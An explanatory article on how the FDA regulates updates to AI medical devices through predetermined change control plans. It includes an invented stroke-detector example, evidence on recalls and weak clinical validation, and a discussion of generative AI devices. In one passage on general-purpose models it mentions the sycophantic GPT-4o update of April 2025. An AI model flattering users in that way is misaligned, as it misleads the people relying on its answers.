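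This works well enough for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years. AI software improves when its manufacturer retrains it on more data, and each retraining could require another application. A manufacturer might leave a known weakness in place to avoid the delay. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

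The FDA approved change plans for individual devices before it wrote general rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the first plans to 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. A change that follows an approved plan needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA published detailed guidance in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends the same three parts for every plan.

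### What a plan contains

1. The planned changes. The FDA's December 2024 text recommends a small number of specific changes, such as retraining to improve accuracy, support for another make of scanner, or better performance in a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates happen automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same one.
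2. The method for making and testing them. The manufacturer describes where new data will come from, how it will retrain the software, which results count as a pass, and how it will tell users about an update. It has to keep the test data separate from the training data, and the two should generally come from different sites.
3. The assessment of their effects. The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and of all the changes combined.

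The manufacturer tests each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. Without the comparison with the original, small losses could add up. If each update were allowed to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, the fifth could be five points less accurate than the device the FDA had reviewed.

If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible when a data file was corrupt, but if a manufacturer finds enough reasons to retest, the update may eventually pass by luck.

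A plan can't cover a new intended use, and it can rarely cover a change in the conditions or patients the device is for. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer sells software that helps doctors assess skin lesions. The plan lets the manufacturer extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard. Offering the software directly to patients would require a new application to the FDA, because the plan doesn't address the risks of patients using it on their own.

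A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't follow the plan's method for making it. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. It probably needs a new application, as it would to change the plan itself. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

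### A retrained stroke detector

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that checks brain scans and moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's list. The authorised version catches 90% of strokes (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of scans that show no stroke. The manufacturer trained it on scans from five hospitals and wants to retrain it on scans from 20 more.

Under its plan, a new version must catch at least 90% of strokes and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of scans without a stroke, when tested on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The table shows how two possible updates do on 2,000 test scans, of which 100 show a stroke. All the figures are invented.

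| Version | Strokes caught | False alarms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised version | 90 of 100 | 190 of 1,900 (10%) | Already on sale |
| Update A | 92 of 100 | 152 of 1,900 (8%) | May ship |
| Update B | 95 of 100 | 266 of 1,900 (14%) | May not ship under the plan |

Update B catches five more strokes than the authorised version but also raises 76 more false alarms. False alarms push other urgent scans down the list, and radiologists may start to ignore a tool that is often wrong. Some hospitals might still accept this trade-off, but the FDA never agreed to it, so the manufacturer has to apply for permission.

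The manufacturer also couldn't use the plan to add brain tumour detection, however accurate. The FDA gives a similar example, in which software that detects misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays is modified to detect collapsed lungs as well.

A larger test also gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity. If Update A catches 92 of 100 strokes, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 85%. If it catches 920 of 1,000, the lowest plausible figure is about 90%. A careful plan would therefore require the larger test or state how much statistical uncertainty is acceptable.

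The manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has described an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the retrained version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). The manufacturer also had to check that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients.

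### How many devices have plans

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. Most don't appear to have a plan for pre-approved changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7%. Just over half of the 28 were in radiology, where software often has a single task and there are plenty of images to test it on.

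The same study found that only 26 of the 168 summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. If the original summary omits this, doctors can't easily tell whether an update has made the device better or worse for their own patients.

A plan also depends on the quality of the first authorisation, because it uses the original device as the standard for updates. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) looked at every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025. It found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357, and only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths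 or readmissions to hospital. An update can therefore pass every test in its plan without anyone knowing whether the device helps patients.

### What recalls and adverse-event reports can detect

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. A recall doesn't always take a device off the market, because the FDA also counts corrections such as software repairs as recalls. A cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), found that few AI devices had been formally withdrawn, and that missing information on clinical performance studies was among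 the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. This supports Lunde's concern about weak evidence at the start, though it doesn't prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls.

The record is also short, because most AI devices have been in use for only a few years. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports fewer than 100 AI devices of any class in 2018. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* covers 1997 to March 2024, by which time the FDA had authorised more than 878 in its moderate-risk class. These studies also provide little evidence about change control plans, because most of the devices in them probably had none.

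Manufacturers, hospitals and others also send the FDA adverse-event reports about injuries and malfunctions. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined these reports for about 950 AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. They concluded that the reporting system was not adequate for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

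Gradual loss of accuracy is especially hard to detect from incident reports. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners and the stroke software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. If the hospital sees 100 strokes a year, the software now misses about 15 instead of 10. Radiologists still read every scan and will catch many of the extra five, so the hospital may not notice anything to report. Even if it counted every miss, it couldn't be sure the software had become less accurate, because software with 90% sensitivity would miss 15 or more strokes by chance in about 7% of years.

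Across 50 such hospitals, the misses would rise from about 500 to 750 a year, far more than chance would explain. To see this, somebody has to collect the software's results from all 50 and compare them with the final diagnoses. Adverse-event reports don't allow this comparison, because they describe single events and leave out the cases where the software worked.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance suggests that manufacturers say how they will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, and whether they have criteria for a rollback. In *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Malek reports that on 30 September 2025 the agency asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well,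 but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

### Whether plans could cover general-purpose models

A change control plan works for the stroke detector because the manufacturer and the FDA can agree beforehand on what counts as a better version. The software has one task, specialists can establish whether a patient had a stroke, and two numbers describe most of what can go wrong.

A general-purpose model has no such list of tasks or failures. A plan based on OpenAI's release tests would have allowed the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. Adding a test for it afterwards helps with that fault but not with faults nobody has anticipated. Companies' own thresholds for dangerous abilities are the nearest equivalent to a plan's limits, but they cover only a few severe risks, and no regulator approves them.

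Retraining can also cause difficulty by giving a model new abilities. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable, and finds that it can now predict the instability. The company must apply to the FDA again before it can offer prediction as a feature. A developer that retrains a chatbot can't hold back an unexpected ability as easily, because users may discover it by asking.

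Regulators could still approve a plan for one use of a general-purpose model. A company that uses such a model to draft radiology reports could set limits on missed or invented findings and test every new version of the model against those limits. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't require a new assessment. This provision also relies on the system having a defined purpose.

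Some of the FDA's testing rules could also work for AI systems without a narrow purpose. An AI developer could compare each update with an older version as well as the latest one, and commit to withholding any update that fails, even if users like it. These practices would catch gradual decline in whatever the developer measures.

### Devices that use generative AI

The FDA told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that it had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images. It has given a few such tools "breakthrough" status, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. It also admits generative AI tools to a pilot programme called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

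In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather ideas, not to set policy. The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on the training of doctors. A device would take standard tests and then be assessed on real cases, perhaps by running in the background while doctors made the decisions.

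Many of these devices will rely on another company's model. If the supplier changes that model, the device may behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. A contract might require the supplier to keep the old version running until the manufacturer has tested the new one. The FDA also suggests that model developers voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, which it could use when reviewing devices built on them. Voluntary submissions may not be enough if the developer of a widely used model declines to make one.

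The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a commentary by a specialist in device regulation, notes that the agency has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Current monitoring is weak, which is a good reason for reluctance. If adverse-event reports can't reveal a five-point fall in a stroke detector's sensitivity, they are unlikely to reveal subtle errors in a chatbot's advice.

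Lenz mainly criticizes the paper for not explaining how a manufacturer should decide what performance is acceptable when the same question can produce different answers. She thinks this should come before any discussion of risk or testing methods. She suggests change control plans could help with devices that change continuously, but a plan needs pass marks, so it can't work until manufacturers and the FDA have settled what performance is acceptable. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each level of risk would require, or which generative AI tools count as medical devices.

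Others are more concerned about who answers for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. These groups have an obvious interest in this, but they are right that developers are better placed to test a model than a doctor who sees one answer at a time. Patient advocates want the FDA to also look at ordinary chatbots, which many people already consult about their health and which the agency does not review.

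The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*), and guidance on AI is among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). But the FDA took more than five years to get from its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices, in 2019, to its final guidance on change control plans. At that pace, guidance on generative AI would arrive in about 2032, although the FDA could authorise individual devices sooner, as it did with the first change control plans.
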